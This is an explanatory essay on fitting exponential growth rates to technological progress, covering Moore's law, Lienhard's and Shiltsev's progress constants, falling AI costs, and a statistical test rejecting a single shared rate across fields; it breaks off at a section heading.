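# Fitting one growth rate to progress in many technologies, and the risks of extrapolating it

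## Progress curves, growth rates and what a common rate could mean

A progress curve shows how the performance or cost of a technology changes over time. In many fields the change has been a roughly constant percentage per year, sometimes for decades. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Engineers and economists have found similar patterns in particle accelerators, lasers, solar panels and DNA sequencing. Because a single number describes a constant rate of change, it is easy to compare very different fields and to extend the trend into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster finds the line or curve that best fits the past data, then extends it beyond them. Success depends on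 picking a suitable curve. Forecasters now also apply the method to the abilities of AI models.

### The straight line and its slope

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 takes as much room as the step from 500 to 1,000. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore rises the same distance every two years, and its plot is a straight line. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains Moore's original chart this way, and adds that the "law" is an observation about a long trend, not a law of nature.

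In symbols, exponential growth is

Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(t/C)

where Q is performance, Q₀ is its value at the start, t is time and e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln Q = ln Q₀ + t/C, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/C.

Q, the performance measure that represents progress on the vertical axis, must be defined before its slope can be interpreted. Most technologies have several possible measures. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, the mechanical engineer Lienhard (1979) noted that a steam power plant might improve in total horsepower, power per unit weight or thermal efficiency. He accepted only measures that technologists had clearly wanted to raise, which included the speed of travel but not the number of passengers in one vehicle. Because progress in clocks means a smaller error, he plotted the inverse of the error, as the number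 of days a clock runs before it is off by one second.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, a more specific measure than the one in the law now named after him. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

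The progress constant, C, is the time in which performance grows by a factor of e. A smaller C means faster progress. Lienhard called this quantity the time constant. The accelerator physicist Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, called it "complexity", on the reasoning that a large C marks a machine or a field that is hard to push forward. Converting C into more familiar figures takes one line each:

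- doubling time = C × ln 2, or about 0.693 × C
- annual growth factor = e^(1/C), with C in years
- C from two data points = (t₂ − t₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

| Progress constant C (years) | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 1 | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 2.89 | 2 | 41% | 32-fold |
| 5 | 3.5 | 22% | 7.4-fold |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10.5% | 2.7-fold |
| 43.3 | 30 | 2.3% | 1.3-fold |

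Moore's law in its usual form, a doubling every two years, gives C = 2/0.693, or about 2.9 years. Transistor counts therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/2.89), or 1.41, each year, which is an increase of 41%. The value of 1/C, 0.35, is the growth rate at any instant. It is easily mistaken for growth of 35% a year, but compounding over twelve months raises it to 41%. A cost that halves every two years has the same C but falls by 29% a year.

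Actual transistor counts agree well with the round number. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. The ratio is about 25 million, its natural logarithm is 17.04, and 50 years divided by 17.04 gives C = 2.93 years, or a doubling time of 2.03 years. This calculation uses only the endpoints. It is more common to fit a line to every point in a chosen span of dates, called the fit window. Shiltsev fitted the years 1971 to 2009 and got C = 2.7.

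A year later Shiltsev (2012), in *Performance evolution and expectations management*, applied the name "Moore's law" to the speed of microprocessors, with a doubling every 20 months, and got C = 2.4. This small difference in C doubles the growth over a decade, from 32-fold at C = 2.9 to 64-fold at C = 2.4. Geometry alone can also change C. If engineers halve the width of the lines on a chip and the gaps between them, four times as many components fit into the same area, so C for components per area is half of C for fineness of line, even though the engineering is the same.

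### Exponential, logistic and superexponential growth

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* gives the example of an economy that invests 10% of its resources in growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested, so it grows by 3% a year. Shiltsev makes a similar argument about engineering teams, which tend to set each goal as a percentage improvement on what they have already achieved. After n steps of m per cent, performance has multiplied by (1 + m/100)^n, which for small steps is close to e^(nm/100). At the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago, about 30 improvements averaging 14% each raised the luminosity, which sets how often the machine produces collisions of interest, about 50-fold. This compounding gives a straight line against time on a log scale only while the steps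 stay the same size and come at regular intervals, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee either.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential, then levels off at a ceiling, much as the efficiency of steam engines flattened after about 1850. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic plot. In the table, the exponential, logistic and superexponential curves all start at 1 with a doubling time of about two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the superexponential curve's doubling time shrinks steadily, reaching one year in year 20.

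| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 28 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 223 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 2,353 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 32,768 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 602,000 |

For the first eight years, the exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 2%. This is well within the scatter of most real series, so an analyst with only the early data could not tell the curves apart, however good the fit. By year 24, the exponential is five times the logistic.

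Even for computing, it is unclear whether progress is exponential. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* cites earlier findings that S-shaped curves are compatible with the growth in transistor performance. Studies of computers over much longer periods instead suggest superexponential improvement, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, conclude from them that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The Roots of Progress offers an explanation that could reconcile some of these findings, in which each technology follows an S-curve and many S-curves added together can make an exponential. Describing progress as "exponential" is therefore best understood as a claim about a particular measure over the period fitted.

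### Describing, forecasting and explaining

A fitted line can summarise a record, predict new or future observations, or help test a hypothesis about causes. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) calls these uses descriptive, predictive and explanatory modelling. Descriptive modelling needs little or no causal theory. Shmueli objects that researchers often assume a model that explains well will also predict well.

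Her reason is partly mathematical. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of the noise that no model can remove, the square of the model's bias, and the error from estimating the model on limited data. Researchers who want to explain something try to minimize bias, because their model has to represent the real mechanism. Forecasters try to minimize the total error, and may do better with a simple, wrong model than with a correct one that has too many parameters to estimate accurately from the data. This matters for technology forecasts because Farmer and Lafond's series often had only 15 or 20 yearly points.

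Moore's two papers show that describing a trend, forecasting from it and explaining it are separate tasks. In 1965 he described chip complexity as having doubled roughly every year so far. He then extended the trend to forecast that the cheapest chips would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He granted that the pace was less certain over the longer term, but expected it to stay much the same for at least a decade. The forecast held up well, although neither it nor the past record explained why complexity doubled.

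Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought chip area and line width could keep improving as before, but that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory design already packed its components almost as tightly as was practical. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, with chips of several million components within ten years. Continued annual doubling from 65,000 components would have given about 67 million.

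The explanation is partial. Moore got the factor of 100 by dividing out the other two factors, not by measuring it. He had also changed his data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the newer points included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memories. Still, before the plotted points had bent, his breakdown gave a reason to expect the rate to change, which a line fitted to the same points could not have done.

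A model can also forecast well without explaining why costs fall. Farmer and Lafond tested a simple model of falling costs by hindcasting, which means forecasting a past date from only the data available before it. They made more than 6,000 forecasts with no information about what had driven costs, and their model predicted the size of its own errors well. They leave the question of why technologies improve at such different speeds to future theory. Formulas that point to different causes can also forecast about equally well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasting to test six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls with the total number of units ever produced, forecast best, but Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's law, in which cost falls with time.

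### Three meanings of a common rate

The most modest claim about many fields is that they follow the same curve shape, each at its own rate. The evidence for this is fairly broad. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports exponential improvement in 28 technology domains, with widely varying annual rates. But these are domains with long measurement records. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) put the number of domains with reliable measurements at more than 30, and these cover less than 15% of US patents. Researchers have rarely if ever made such measurements in software and clinical medicine. Even if the shape were universal, a forecaster could not get a new field's rate from the shape alone.

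A much stronger claim is that all fields share one rate. If they did, the C measured for telescopes would also apply to lasers. Lienhard came close to claiming this for the period before the 1830s, when he found rates of improvement nearly constant. To explain this, he proposed that technologists have about thirty years of full inventive productivity, and that in that time neither they nor their society will demand or absorb a greater percentage improvement in a device than they have come to expect. If everyone expected a doubling per working lifetime, C would be 30/ln 2, or 43 years, for every device. Lienhard did not think the expected multiple had to be the same everywhere, and he found far faster growth in later technologies.

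For estimates from different fields to support a shared rate, they should differ by no more than the uncertainty in each. An average alone does not show a shared rate, because any set of estimates has an average. If two fields have C = 2 and C = 8 years, for example, their average of 5 implies 7.4-fold growth in a decade, but the fields themselves grow 148-fold and 3.5-fold.

Fields might instead differ in rate and share only a deeper parameter, such as how random shocks behave. Farmer and Lafond's model is of this kind. The change in the logarithm of a technology's cost from one year to the next is

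μ + vₜ + θ·vₜ₋₁

where μ is the drift, the average yearly change; vₜ is this year's random shock; and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that carries over into this year. Each of their 53 technologies has its own drift and its own typical size of shock. All have the same θ, for which 0.63 best matched the observed forecast errors. With that value, a surprise fall in cost of 10% tends to bring a further fall of about 6% the next year, on top of the drift. After adjustment for each technology's volatility and for how far ahead the forecast looked, the errors for all 53 followed roughly one distribution. So the common element is how far forecasts tend to miss, which is compatible with very different speeds of progress.

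Farmer and Lafond's series were too short to estimate θ reliably for each technology, so they pooled the data, using many technologies to estimate a single θ that they assumed all of them shared. They say it would be surprising if θ did not vary. When they forecast the price of solar modules, they estimated the drift and volatility from 33 years of solar prices alone. They used data from other technologies only to estimate θ and as evidence that the error bands could be trusted.

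## Two attempts to describe many fields with one parameter

Lienhard in 1979 and Shiltsev in 2011 each took a list of unrelated fields, described the progress of each field with a single constant, and looked for a pattern in the constants. Lienhard wanted to know whether the pace of improvement had changed over five centuries, while Shiltsev wanted to measure how hard a scientific problem is. Particle accelerators, computers and chips appear on both lists, so the two sets of constants can be partly checked against each other.

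### Which technologies Lienhard let in

Lienhard listed only technologies that a few inventions could not bring to completion. Each also needed a numerical measure that engineers had wanted to raise and that was limited only by ingenuity and the state of supporting technologies. He excluded size for its own sake, which ruled out the spans of bridges, the heights of buildings and the weights of ships. The *Guinness Book of World Records*, which supplied four of his examples, had data on all of these, and some of the omitted cases would have helped his argument. He included well depths and altitude records because people wanted the oil and wanted to learn about the upper atmosphere. He left out diving records set with only breathing gear because the human body limits them.

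Lienhard also ends a technology's series in two cases. The first is when a new development changes the character of the device, which he treats as replacing the old technology. Electrical clocks took over in the 1920s, so the series for mechanical clocks ends there. The second is when further invention can no longer raise the measure indefinitely, at which point he calls the technology complete. Steam plants reached that stage around 1850, as their materials and the second law of thermodynamics began to limit their efficiency.

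These two rules remove many of the stretches in which a technology's growth rate would visibly change, because a replacement usually speeds progress up and a completion slows it down. Applying them also takes judgment. For example, the land-speed series counts as one technology even though it runs from a steam car of 1784 through railways to the record-breaking cars of the 1960s, while the aeroplane counts as a replacement and has its own series.

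### Fourteen time constants

The rule Lienhard fitted to each series says that performance grows n-fold in every working life of 30 years:

Q = Q₀ · n^((t − t₀)/30), which gives C = 30/ln n

Low-temperature technology shows how C is calculated. Colder is better, but temperature can't fall below absolute zero, so he used its inverse, 1/T, with T in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and subtracted the value at room temperature. The first refrigerator in the series reached 233 K in 1860 and scores 0.00093. A method from 1932 reached 0.7 K and scores 1.425, a 1,530-fold rise in 72 years. The natural logarithm of 1,530 is 7.33, and 72/7.33 gives C = 9.8 years, the same as his fit to the whole series. This result depends heavily on the choice of scale. If the scale is degrees below room temperature instead, the two scores are 65 and 297, and C is 47 years.

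The table has all 14 of Lienhard's technologies, in order of the first date in each series.

| Technology | Dates | C (years) | Growth per 30 years (n) | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | 1400–1920 | 45.1 | 1.95 | accuracy |
| Steam power | 1742–1850 | 32.6 | 2.5 | thermal efficiency |
| Human flight | 1792–1961 | 31.0 | 2.64 | maximum height |
| Land transport | 1803–1965 | 48.5 | 1.86 | speed |
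| Drilled wells | 1841–1962 | 32.5 | 2.52 | depth |
| Low temperatures | 1860–1936 | 9.8 | 21.5 | inverse temperature |
| Diving vehicles | 1865–1960 | 24.2 | 3.46 | depth |
| Incandescent light | 1880–1960 | 16.1 | 6.4 | lumens per watt |
| Air transport | 1884–1967 | 13 | 10.1 | speed |
| Radio | 1896–1960 | 3.1 | 18,500 | broadcast frequency |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | 1926–1957 | 4.5 | 807 | maximum height |
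| Particle accelerators | 1930–1960 | 2.6 | 100,000 | particle energy |
| Computers | 1945–1970 | 1.1 | 10¹² | bits per addition time |
| Integrated circuits | 1959–1976 | 1.4 | 2 × 10⁹ | components per circuit |

Lienhard read the values for light, radio, accelerators and computers off curves that Starr and Rudman had published in *Science* in 1973, and took those for circuits from a 1977 article by Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit. Starr and Rudman had also proposed exponential growth, with a time constant that depends on the technology's potential payoff, the priority society gives it and the resources available, but they did not quantify these influences. Lienhard used n alone because he could measure it.

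Some of the 30-year factors are extrapolated beyond the observed data. The two-billion-fold figure for circuits comes from 17 years of data, and the trillion-fold figure for computers from 25. Comparing values of C is safer because it doesn't require extending each series to 30 years.

### Three claims about the rate of progress

The nearly constant rate that Lienhard found before the 1830s corresponds to a C of around 40 years. Four of his series begin that early: clocks, steam power, human flight and land transport. Their constants average 39 years and range from 31 to 48.5, which means growth of between about eightfold and 25-fold per century. "Nearly constant" is therefore a generous description, though all four rates are slow by later standards.

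The evidence from flight is weaker than the table suggests. Balloonists went from 84 feet to 9,000 feet within seven weeks in 1783, then made little progress for well over a century, until fliers had breathing equipment. In the text, the fitted height data run from 1923 to 1957, but in the table they run from 1792 to 1961. If the text is right, the 31-year constant is evidence only about the twentieth century.

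He also claims that a technology keeps its rate of improvement once it is established. His best example is land transport, whose speed kept rising 1.86-fold per working life after newer technologies began improving much faster in the 1830s, and even after aircraft had overtaken it. He infers a kind of conservatism, in which society demands or tolerates faster improvement in new devices but never in old ones.

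Later work by Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) supports part of this. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* examined 28 technology domains and found that the logarithm of performance closely followed a straight line over time in every one, with confidence intervals and statistical tests also supporting the quality of the fit. But a straight line that fits a whole record well can hide long departures from it. In Lienhard's clock data, the astronomer Bradley's clock of 1758 took 9.8 days to drift by a second, while the Greenwich Observatory's clock of 1850 took only 6.7. Accuracy had not improved in nearly a century, though Lienhard's line rises about eightfold over the same period.

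Chips are a harder case for Lienhard. Components per circuit had C = 1.4 years from 1959 to 1976, about half of Shiltsev's 2.7 for transistors per chip. The slower growth continued for decades, so neither a replacement nor a completion can explain the change. The constants for accelerator energy also conflict, with 2.6 years in Lienhard's table and 5.2 in Shiltsev's.

The boldest claim concerns technologies that began after the 1830s. Each keeps a fixed rate, according to Lienhard, but the later a technology begins, the faster that rate is. He plotted C against the date each technology began and fitted a line to the ten later ones:

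C = 40 · e^(−(t₀ − 1832)/35.8)

Here t₀ is the year a technology begins, and 1832 is the year the falling line meets the old level of 40 years. The time constant for new technologies shrinks by a factor of e about every 36 years. The correlation coefficient is 0.92. He describes technology as becoming "self-excited", because the faster engineers saw it improve, the faster they required it to improve. To explain how this happened, he cites historians and Whitehead's remark that the nineteenth century's greatest invention was the method of invention itself, meaning research laboratories, design departments and a large class of trained engineers.

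He says that this result rests on "an enormous amount of data" and shows "unequivocally" that technology has fed on itself since the 1830s. The individual constants are based on many measurements, but the historical curve has only 14 points, and the ten that produce the decline can be explained in two ways. Newer technologies may improve faster, or electronic technologies may improve faster and happen to be new. The four fastest technologies, radio, accelerators, computers and circuits, are all electrical or electronic, while drilled wells and diving vehicles, begun in 1841 and 1865, improved at about the same pace as the old mechanical crafts. Slow new technologies are also easy to overlook. A technology begun in 1930 with C = 40 years would have improved less than 3.5-fold by 1979, too little to attract much attention from people drawing growth curves.

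### Five million-fold in a decade

For a device invented in 1979, the formula gives C = 0.66 years, or about eight months. Lienhard concluded that if the trend continued, such devices should improve by a factor of five million every decade. A decade contains 15.2 periods of 0.66 years, so the improvement would be a factor of e^15.2, or just under four million. A factor of five million would require C to be 7.8 months, so he evidently rounded somewhere.

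The rounding is harmless, but the forecast is fragile because any error in C ends up in an exponent. His points scatter around the line by up to about a factor of two. Radio has C = 3.1 years where the line gives 6.7, and low temperatures have 9.8 where the line gives 18.3. For a device of 1979, growth in a decade would be about 2,000-fold if C were twice the line's value, and more than ten trillion-fold if C were half of it.

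Most rates measured since give a C much longer than 0.66 years. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports rates of 3 to 65% a year for the 28 domains. It defines the rate as the slope of ln Q, so C ranges from 33 years down to 1.5, and the fastest domain improves about 670-fold in a decade. Lienhard would have expected slow rates for old technologies such as electric motors, but the domains also include magnetic resonance imaging and modern computing.

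MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes a wider survey, in which Singh, Triulzi and Magee used the position of patents in the citation network to predict improvement rates for 1,757 domains. More than 80% of the domains have predicted rates below 25% a year, which would be roughly a tenfold improvement in a decade. The fastest domain, a class of information-exchange systems, has a predicted rate of 216%. If that is ordinary yearly growth, the domain improves by a factor of 3.2 a year and about 100,000 a decade. If it is instead the slope of ln Q, the domain would exceed the 1979 forecast, though its rate is inferred from patents and not from performance data.

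The price of AI is falling faster than in that forecast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, which makes C = 1/ln 13 = 0.39 years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this decline is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times that of computing power and 18 times that of lithium batteries. If these are ratios of logarithmic rates, C is about 1.6 years for sequencing, 2.3 for computing and 7 for batteries, all slower than the line of 1979.

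The AI figure depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another. Those rates correspond to C = 0.31 and 0.85 years, one below and one above Lienhard's 0.66.

AI does not fit his curve either, because the curve keeps falling after 1979. For a technology begun in 2020, it gives C = 0.21 years, or 118-fold growth a year. A 13-fold fall in price is very fast, but still far slower than the curve requires.

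### Shiltsev's relation and his table

Shiltsev writes the exponential law as a product:

C · P = T

P, the performance gain, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial performance, and T is the time the gain took. Shiltsev's 2023 CERN talk, *Complexity*, uses the example of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose luminosity rose 100-fold in the eight years from 2010 to 2018. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so C = T/P = 8/4.6 = 1.74 years. The relation can also be used for planning. On a machine with C = 2 years, a further tenfold gain (P = 2.3) should take 4.6 years.

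The talk's name for this is the "CPT theorem", a pun on a theorem about charge, parity and time in particle physics. Any two measurements of a rising quantity give a P and a T, and C is defined as their ratio, so the relation isn't a theorem in the ordinary sense. It has empirical content only where C stays the same across further measurements.

Shiltsev calculated C for the luminosity of eight colliders and for ten other series. For the colliders, C ranges from 1.6 ± 0.1 years for the SLC (1989–1997) to 4.4 ± 0.4 years for CESR (1984–1997), both electron-positron machines. The other values are below, with the yearly growth each implies.

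| Series | C (years) | Dates | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computers | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 1993–2010 | 87% |
| Fusion reactors | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 1969–1999 | 52% |
| Transistors per chip | 2.7 ± 0.05 | 1971–2009 | 45% |
| Galaxies surveyed | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 1985–1990 | 40% |
| Light per LED | 3.3 ± 0.1 | 1969–2000 | 35% |
| Most powerful lasers | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 1975–2000 | 35% |
| Protein structures | 4.2 ± 0.2 | 1976–2010 | 27% |
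| Search for exoplanets | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 1991–2010 | 27% |
| Energy of accelerators | 5.2 ± 0.3 | 1930–1990 | 21% |
| Protons accelerated | 7.2 ± 0.6 | 1960–2009 | 15% |

Shiltsev's performance measures are more varied than Lienhard's. For fusion, the measure is the "triple product" of a plasma's temperature, its density and the time for which the reactor confines it. For protons, it is the record number in a single pulse. For exoplanets and protein structures, it is the number of new results each year, which depends on how many people are looking as well as how good their instruments are. For LEDs, Shiltsev used Haitz's law, a published rule of thumb that the light from one LED package grows 20-fold every decade. Under the same law, the cost per unit of light falls tenfold every decade, and using that measure would have given C = 4.3 instead of 3.3.

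The errors come from the scatter of the points around the best exponential fit. They reflect how well one line fits the data for the chosen dates and measure, but not how the result would change with a different choice. Even so, the gap between the fastest and slowest entries is many times larger than the errors, which counts against the idea that all fields share one rate.

Some of the dates are doubtful too. The text says that the galaxy series covers "the past 25 years", or roughly 1985 to 2010, but the table gives 1985–1990, as does its reprint in Shiltsev (2012), in *Reflections on the Nature of Genius*. The table's end date should probably be 2010, since the text describes the whole era of digital sky surveys. The difference matters because, at C = 3.0, the number of galaxies grows about fivefold in five years and more than 4,000-fold in 25, and an error of 0.1 in C has a much larger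 effect over the longer period. For protein structures, the discrepancy is smaller. The text gives C = 4.2 for 1975–2005 and says that progress slowed afterwards, while the table gives the same value for 1976–2010.

Several of these fields are young enough to test Lienhard's claim that newer technologies improve faster. If each field's starting date is its first year of data, his line gives C = 0.9 years for LEDs (Shiltsev measured 3.3), 0.6 for digital galaxy surveys (3.0) and 0.5 for the search for exoplanets (4.2). The search for exoplanets would have had to begin in about 1913 to fall on the line. The fastest computers do have the smallest C and the latest first date in the table, 1993, but computing was already decades old by then.

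Both lists favour fields already known for rapid progress. In *Reflections on the Nature of Genius*, Shiltsev assumes an average C of about 20 to 50 years for some 200 modern sciences. This is a rough guess with no data behind it, but if it is anywhere near right, the values between 1.6 and 7.2 describe exceptional fields, and the typical science advances about as slowly as mechanical clocks did.

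### Adding up the parts of a collider

A machine's performance is often a product of factors, each of which improves at its own pace. For a system S made of subsystems S₁, S₂ and so on, Shiltsev gives the rule

1/C_S ≤ 1/C_S₁ + 1/C_S₂ + ...

He uses the Tevatron as an example and splits its luminosity into three factors: the number of protons (C of about 20 years), the number of antiprotons (2.8 years), and how tightly the machine squeezes its beams (6.2 years). The luminosity as a whole had C = 2.0 ± 0.2 years from 2002 to 2007.

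The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so growth rates add. If luminosity is the product of these three factors and nothing else, the two sides of the rule must be equal:

1/20 + 1/2.8 + 1/6.2 = 0.050 + 0.357 + 0.161 = 0.568 per year

A growth rate of 0.568 per year gives C = 1.76 years, or about 1.8. The observed C is 2.0 years, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.5 per year. Over five years, the three factors together should have raised the luminosity 17-fold, but at C = 2.0 it rises only 12-fold, about 30% less than expected.

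One possible reason is that a fourth factor got worse, by about 7% a year, as the others improved. Pushing more particles into tighter beams can have side effects, and Shiltsev lists beam instabilities and losses among the problems the Tevatron's physicists had to manage. Another possible reason is that the fits for the parts and for the whole cover slightly different months. But statistical error alone may explain the gap, since 1.76 is little more than one standard error below 2.0, even before allowing for errors in the three factors, which Shiltsev doesn't give.

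So the "≤" does not always hold. The two sides are equal when the list of factors is complete. If a missing factor deteriorates, as at the Tevatron, the whole improves more slowly than the sum of the listed parts. A missing factor that improves would make the whole improve faster than that sum, which would violate the "≤".

Adding growth rates is still useful for dividing total growth among its factors. Antiprotons account for 63% of the Tevatron's logarithmic growth, beam compression for 28% and protons for 9%. The same method gives a rough estimate of what else made computers faster. The speed of the fastest machines grew at 1/1.6 = 0.625 a year and transistors per chip at 1/2.7 = 0.370, which leaves 0.255 a year, or C = 3.9 years, for everything else, including architecture, communication and clock speed. This estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best, because the two series cover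 different years and transistor count is only loosely a factor of speed.

### Is C a measure of complexity?

Because rates add, a system whose parts are all improving has a smaller C than any of its parts. If C measures complexity, the Tevatron was less complex than its own antiproton supply. Shiltsev himself points out this oddity and notes that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce a process, is larger for the whole than for any part.

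He gives two other caveats. The first is that C varies with time. At the Tevatron it was 0.7 years during start-up, 2.0 in the middle period and 8.6 towards the end. By this measure the machine became 12 times as "complex" in ten years, although its magnets and tunnel stayed much the same, because its physicists were running out of improvements to make. The second is that C also reflects money and social priority. Spending on computers, he says, exceeds spending on the search for exoplanets by several orders of magnitude. This caveat brings back Starr and Rudman's factors of payoff, priority and resources. A large C may belong to a hard problem or to a neglected one, and C alone is not enough to distinguish them.

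Shiltsev calls fusion extremely difficult and complex, and notes that a leading reactor, JET in England, produced 16 megawatts for about a second some six decades after physicists understood the reaction. Yet fusion's C of 2.4 would make it easier than putting more transistors on a chip. The triple product grew by a factor of more than 200,000 in 30 years, but it started very far from what a power plant needs. C doesn't reflect that distance because it measures only the pace of progress.

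The explanation is also circular if complexity is defined as C, because "complex systems improve slowly" is then true by definition and explains nothing. Testing the claim requires a measure of complexity that doesn't come from the progress curve. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reviews one, from a model by McNerney and colleagues, which counts how many other components a typical component affects. When engineers change one component, they disturb all the components linked to it, and they keep the change only if the whole device improves, so more links mean fewer successful changes. In the version that Basnet and Magee built on this idea, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of links, so doubling the links doubles C, other things being equal.

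By 2023 Shiltsev had moved in the same direction. On a slide in the CERN talk, he restated C · P = T and added, with a question mark, that C is "more like 'difficulty'". He separated the complexity of designing and building an accelerator from the complexity of bringing it up to its energy and then to its full performance. He scored design and construction by counting parts. One element scores 1, ten score 2, a hundred score 3, and unfamiliar technology adds a point or more. In an illustrative tally of this kind, the LHC gets 8 and the Tevatron 9.5. The LHC scores higher for its magnets, but the Tevatron gets two extra points for producing and cooling particles, which the LHC does without. The Tevatron also has the larger C, 2.0 against 1.74, although the difference is barely larger than the error in the Tevatron's figure.

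## Whether different fields share a rate

The ten fields in Shiltsev's table have progress constants between 1.6 and 7.2 years, and all but one of the errors he gives are under 10%. Whether one value could represent all ten depends on how large the differences between fields are relative to the errors. That comparison also determines how much a forecaster should rely on other fields when a new field has little data.

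### Complete, partial and no pooling

Complete pooling fits a single rate to all fields, as if they were repeated measurements of the same thing. No pooling fits each field from its own data alone. Partial pooling estimates a separate rate for each field but pulls it towards the group average, and pulls hardest where the field's own data are weakest:

x̂ = w·x + (1 − w)·m, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here x is the field's own estimate, s is its standard error, m is the group average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across fields. The formula reduces to complete pooling if all fields share one rate, since τ and w are then zero, and approaches no pooling if the fields differ greatly, since w is then close to 1.

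*Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) compares the three approaches on data from seven tools, some with very few measurements. Summed over the tools, the mean squared error was 0.234 with no pooling, 0.187 with complete pooling and 0.176 with partial pooling. No pooling did badly for the tools with few measurements. Complete pooling did slightly better than partial pooling on two of the tools, so the tools must have been fairly alike, but fields of technology may not be.

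Pooling growth rates across technologies changes the central forecast for each technology, whereas pooling only forecast errors, as Farmer and Lafond did, leaves it unchanged.

### A test on ten constants

Suppose all ten fields have the same true C and differ only through measurement error. The best estimate of the shared value is then a mean that weights each field by 1/s². The heterogeneity statistic adds up the squared distances from that mean, each divided by the field's squared error:

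H = Σ (Cᵢ − C̄)² / sᵢ²

(The usual symbol for H is Q, but Q stands for performance here.) With ten fields and one estimated mean, H has nine degrees of freedom. If the fields shared one C, H would average 9 and exceed 16.9 only one time in twenty.

| Series | C ± error (years) | Weight, 1/s² | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computers | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 100 | 141 |
| Fusion reactors | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 25 | 4 |
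| Transistors per chip | 2.7 ± 0.05 | 400 | 3 |
| Galaxies surveyed | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 100 | 4 |
| Light per LED | 3.3 ± 0.1 | 100 | 26 |
| Most powerful lasers | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Protein structures | 4.2 ± 0.2 | 25 | 50 |
| Search for exoplanets | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 11 | 22 |
| Energy of accelerators | 5.2 ± 0.3 | 11 | 65 |
| Protons accelerated | 7.2 ± 0.6 | 3 | 54 |

The weighted mean is 2.79 years and H is 370, so the test firmly rejects a single shared rate.

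The calculation treats Shiltsev's errors as standard errors, although Shiltsev describes them only as root-mean-square deviations from the best exponential fit. They may well be too small, but they would have to be 4.7 times as large before H fell to 16.9. The test also assumes that the ten estimates are independent, which is doubtful for transistors and computers. Leaving out the transistors, which carry half the total weight, gives H = 364 on eight degrees of freedom, and leaving out the fastest computers instead gives 208.

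The average is less certain than the conclusion about whether the fields share a rate. The plain mean of the ten constants is 3.7 years, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Applying the same weighting to growth rates, 1/C, instead of to C gives an average rate of 0.29 per year, equivalent to C = 3.4 years, and raises H to about 520. The same ten fields therefore have at least three defensible averages. Over a decade, the weighted mean of C implies 36-fold growth, the plain mean of C implies 15-fold, and the weighted mean of 1/C implies 18-fold.

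No single value of C describes all the fields well. Over ten years, the fastest computers (C = 1.6) grow 518-fold and protons (C = 7.2) grow fourfold. A forecaster who used the weighted mean for every field would predict 36-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of 14 for the fastest computers and too high by a factor of nine for protons.

Partial pooling barely changes these estimates, so it adds little for fields with decades of data. Subtracting the average squared error from the variance of the ten constants leaves a standard deviation between fields (τ) of about 1.6 years, far larger than most of the errors. Pooling moves the constant for lasers from 3.3 to 3.34 years and the one for protons from 7.2 to 6.75.

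### Twenty-eight measured domains

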